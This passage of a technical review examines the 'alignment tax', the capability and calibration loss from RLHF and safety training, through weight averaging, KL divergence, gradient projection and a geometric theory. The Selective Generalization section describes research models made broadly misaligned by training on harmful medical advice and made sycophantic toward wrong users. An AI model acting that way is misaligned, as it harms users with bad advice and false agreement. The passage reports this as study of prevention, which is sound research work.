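"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" uses features to explain why averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF helps. In its simplified classifiers, each model relies on several weak features, any of which can fail. An averaged model uses the features of both models, which are less likely to fail together. This helps when the two tasks have the same labels, but has no effect when they have none in common. The researchers expected tasks to share more in a network's early layers, so they averaged only the first eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers. Both the reward and the benchmark scores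 improved, so the RLHF model had lost more ability before averaging than its reward required.

They then gave each third of the network its own averaging weight and applied the method to two existing models:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
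| Averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

If these differences are real, neither original model had the smallest loss possible at its win rate. Some of the differences are tiny, though, and the table has no error bars. (The averaged Zephyr-7B-β used α = 0.2, which by the paper's formula puts it much closer to the reference than to the trained model. That would be surprising for a model with a higher win rate, so the experiments may have used the opposite convention.)

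Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that post-training also damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time when it does. If preference training squares the odds in favor of that answer, its probability rises to 84%, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.057 nats. The most likely answer stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the model is now overconfident by 14 percentage points.

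Hu and colleagues averaged weights from before and after alignment and obtained models that were more accurate than either original model and had recovered much of the lost calibration. Averaging can also raise accuracy above that of both original models under the exponential tilt. In the example with confident mistakes, the reference is right 50% of the time and the tilt with β = 0.2 is right 6% of the time. Averaging the two with α = 0.2 gives the tilt with β = 1, which is right 62% of the time, but this also lowers the average reward from 1.94 to 0.96. Higher accuracy in a merged model is therefore evidence of an avoidable tax only if the merged model is as well aligned as the one it replaces.

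### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the most direct test of whether divergence predicts lost ability. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained some by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and others by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

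At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those given supervised training. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat about 500 times per method. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and both training methods fell on the same curve. In the language models, a quadratic explained 71%, and they attribute the rest to noise in their estimates.

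They measured KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite direction from the usual penalty, on prompts from the new task. The usual direction did almost as well in the small network, explaining 93% of the variation. Total variation explained 80%, and measures of change in the weights or internal activations explained between 34% and 58%.

The researchers measured divergence on digits, but the network forgot how to classify clothing, so no bound derived from the divergence predicts this result. The result suggests that changes in a network's behavior on one set of prompts tend to carry over to others in proportion to their size, at least within one experiment. It doesn't provide a general conversion from nats to benchmark points, since the researchers fitted separate curves to the small network and the language models.

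Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether lowering the divergence reduces forgetting. They gave the small network training labels chosen to achieve perfect accuracy with the least divergence from its original predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. (The paper says the labels minimize the reversed divergence, but that is infinite for any perfectly accurate policy if the reference ever makes a mistake. The usual direction gives the familiar answer of removing the wrong labels and scaling up the rest.)

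Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task and found that reinforcement learning diverged less because it trains on the model's own responses. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference. They also offer a theorem that reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the least divergence, even without a penalty. The detailed version assumes that every policy the model can represent gives some probability to every response, and that one of these policies is always right. Both assumptions can hold only if there are no wrong responses, so the theorem can at best describe a limit that training approaches.

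The experiments rewarded correct answers rather than safe or agreeable ones, so they are only indirect evidence about preference training. Gao and colleagues advised against using divergence to compare how far different methods had optimized a preference reward, but forgetting may not follow the same pattern as that optimization.

### Reasoning lost to safety training

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering, can become less safe as they learn to reason. *Safety Tax* (2025) examines the effects of further training to restore their safety. Training on SafeChain, a set of safety examples with reasoning, reduced harmful answers but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on another dataset, DirectRefusal, restored more safety but lowered reasoning accuracy further.

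These results show a trade-off between two datasets, but neither dataset necessarily gives the smallest loss at its level of safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) likewise defines the tax as any drop in reasoning relative to the model before safety training, though part of that drop may be avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

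*Safety Tax* also suggests that training data may reduce capability less when it resembles the model's own output. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, since a model needs to change little to imitate text it might have written itself. SafeChain came from a large DeepSeek model, so it should resemble the output of other DeepSeek models more than that of unrelated ones. But SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less in DeepSeek-32B than in the other models, so DeepSeek-32B's smaller capability loss may simply reflect a weaker effect from the safety training.

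### Removing the conflicting part of an update

If safety training damages other abilities through shared parameters, one remedy is to remove the part of each update that causes the damage. The method of Sun and colleagues, called OGPSA, first computes gradients on small samples of general data. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the loss on that data fastest. From these gradients the method constructs perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, then replaces the safety gradient s with

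s − ⟨s,u₁⟩·u₁ − ⟨s,u₂⟩·u₂ − …

where ⟨s,u⟩ is the component of s along u. A sufficiently small step in the remaining direction leaves the losses on the general data almost unchanged. The general gradients change as training proceeds, so the method recomputes them every few steps.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using supervised safety training followed by DPO. Higher scores are better throughout:

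| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With projection | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 73.44 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | 50.00 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 60.44 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.62 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 72.93 |

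Projection cut the loss in instruction following from 12.4 points to 0.4. Two of the four safety scores rose and two fell, none by more than 2.2 points, so most of the original loss in instruction following was not needed to reach roughly that level of safety. However, the loss on MMLU rose from 1.4 points to 2.9.

Weight averaging was less successful here than in Lin and colleagues' experiments. It recovered most of the instruction-following score but lost 22 points on StrongReject. The safety levels are too different to tell whether averaging improved the trade-off or only undid part of the safety training.

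The paper's headline figure, the average percentage change across ten tests, exaggerates how broad the improvement from projection was. Projection raises the average from 33.98% to 42.74%, but about 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.53 to 3.03. Sun and colleagues do advise readers to look at the individual tests. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the safety scores changed too much for a comparison at equal alignment. With projection, the WildChat score fell from 59.40 to 45.80, while the score on a stereotyping test rose from 72.61 to 88.12.

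The choice of general data also matters. In an experiment with DPO alone, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.57 without projection. With projection, it fell only to 3.17 when the protected gradient came from truthfulness data, but to 1.94 when the gradient came from helpfulness data.

### A KL penalty on prompts worth protecting

A KL penalty can also target particular behavior if developers apply it to separate prompts. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this by using the penalty to preserve alignment, rather than capability, while the model learned a new task. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). They wanted to confine the bad behavior to medical questions, as a test case for skills that are useful only in their proper context.

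Adding about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to the training data, to protect the model's behavior elsewhere, didn't improve general alignment. Giving the examples more weight did, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty on the same examples, or DPO with aligned and misaligned answers, gave the best trade-offs among the seven methods tested, though neither removed the conflict between general alignment and learning the task.

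A KL penalty is nearly equivalent to mixing in examples only if the reference model fits those examples well. Examples written by someone else pull the model toward that person's answers, whereas the penalty keeps it near the reference model's answers, which may explain the difference.

A second experiment trained a small Gemma model on math problems in which users were always right. This made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. A KL penalty again looked promising, and gradient projection gave the best balance, but the results varied widely across six training runs. Examples prevented the model from agreeing with wrong answers only on the type of math problem they covered.

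Azarbal and colleagues also show how much training can hurt performance on prompts it leaves out. They trained a Gemma model to 100% accuracy at coloring points according to a rule and a trigger word. They then reversed the colors for words describing positive emotions and trained on those words alone. Accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. An exact solution to the penalized problem would have left those categories unchanged, so the whole loss came from how the network generalized.

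### The tax as an angle between two directions

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a formal account based on a model's internal activations instead of its response probabilities. It assumes that safety and each capability are each represented by a direction in activation space. Alignment shifts the activations by a vector δ of length at most B. The gain in safety is the component of δ along the safety direction, and the change in a capability is the component of δ along that capability's direction.

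If the angle between the two directions is a, the greatest safety gain S for a given capability change C is

S = C·cos a + sin a·√(B² − C²)

This curve is part of an ellipse. We can ignore any part of δ perpendicular to both directions, since it uses up the budget without changing either score. We then find the farthest point along the safety direction inside a circle of radius B, given the component along the capability direction.

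Young defines the tax rate τ for a single capability as cos² a, where a is the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. For several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the capability directions. The greatest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B·√(1 − τ), where B is the greatest gain possible without that constraint. If τ is 0.01, 99.5% of the possible safety gain is available with no change in capability.

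Under the paper's formula, S equals C at an angle of zero, so safety and capability rise together. The paper nonetheless treats this angle as the worst case, in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability. A conflict requires an angle above 90 degrees, where the cosine is negative. Because the tax rate τ is a square, it is the same whether the cosine is 0.5 or −0.5, although pursuing safety alone raises capability in the first case and lowers it in the second. The tax rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but can't show whether safety training causes a loss.

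Young also argues that preserving a capability can reduce the conflict between two safety goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. But adding a constraint can't make possible any combination of gains that wasn't possible without it. Suppose the goals are perpendicular, and the capability direction has a component of 0.5 along one and −0.5 along the other. Holding the capability fixed raises the cosine between the remaining parts of the goals from 0 to 1/3, but it also shortens those parts. The largest equal gain in both goals is 0.707·B with or without the constraint.

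The paper reports no experiments. It shows that several earlier findings, including those of Lin and colleagues, fit the theory, but says that other models would fit them too, so they aren't evidence for it. It attributes the large losses in reasoning to an overlap between reasoning and safety without measuring the angle between the two.

### Comparing the two accounts

For small changes to the policy, the KL-based theory gives the same ellipse. The new policy can be written as π_ref(y)·(1 + h(y)), where h averages to zero under the reference. If h is small, the KL divergence is about half the average of h², and the changes in reward and accuracy are the averages of r·h and g·h. This is the same geometry as in Young's problem, with √(2·KL) as the budget and the correlation between reward and correctness as the cosine. This version doesn't assume that safety or capability corresponds to a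 direction inside the network.

The policy with the least divergence at a given reward need not have the lowest tax. Suppose the reference is right 60% of the time and the correlation between reward and correctness is −0.5. At 0.01 nats, the exponentially tilted policy, which has the least divergence for its reward, raises the average reward by 0.141 standard deviations and lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points. Another policy with the same divergence can raise the reward by 0.122 standard deviations with no loss of accuracy. At 0.0133 nats, a policy can match the tilted policy's reward with no loss of accuracy, so a third more divergence removes the whole tax. One way to find such a policy is to add a suitable multiple of the capability score to the reward.

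The accounts differ for larger changes. Young acknowledges that his theory is local and that the safety and capability directions may rotate during training. Where this linear theory holds, averaging the weights scales every gain and loss by the same factor, so a merged model's accuracy must lie between its parents' accuracies. The merged models of Hu and colleagues were more accurate than both parents, so they must lie outside the range where the theory holds. The exponential tilt doesn't have this restriction.

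Young also predicts how the tax rate changes with model size, which the divergence theory does not. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so m capabilities with no real connection to safety should add about m/d to the tax rate. That contribution shrinks as models get wider. A capability that depends on the same knowledge as a danger, as advanced chemistry might, should keep its overlap with safety at any size. Young suggests plotting the loss on each task against model width to tell the two kinds of capability apart.

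Sun and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 allow a rough check. The table gives the points lost in ordinary safety training, without projection:

| Parameters | Instruction following, supervised | Instruction following, DPO | MMLU, supervised | MMLU, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.4 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

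Only the loss of instruction following under DPO falls steadily with model size. DPO also improved safety less in the largest model, raising its StrongReject score by 19 points, compared with 36 in the smallest. Supervised training raised the score by about the same amount in both, 48 points in the smallest and 46 in the largest, but the largest model lost more instruction-following ability than the smallest did.

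Shenfeld and colleagues also found no improvement with size when they repeated supervised training on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but high accuracy on the new task still required substantial forgetting. That experiment didn't involve safety, so it doesn't test Young's prediction directly. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between divergence and forgetting remains untested in the largest current models.
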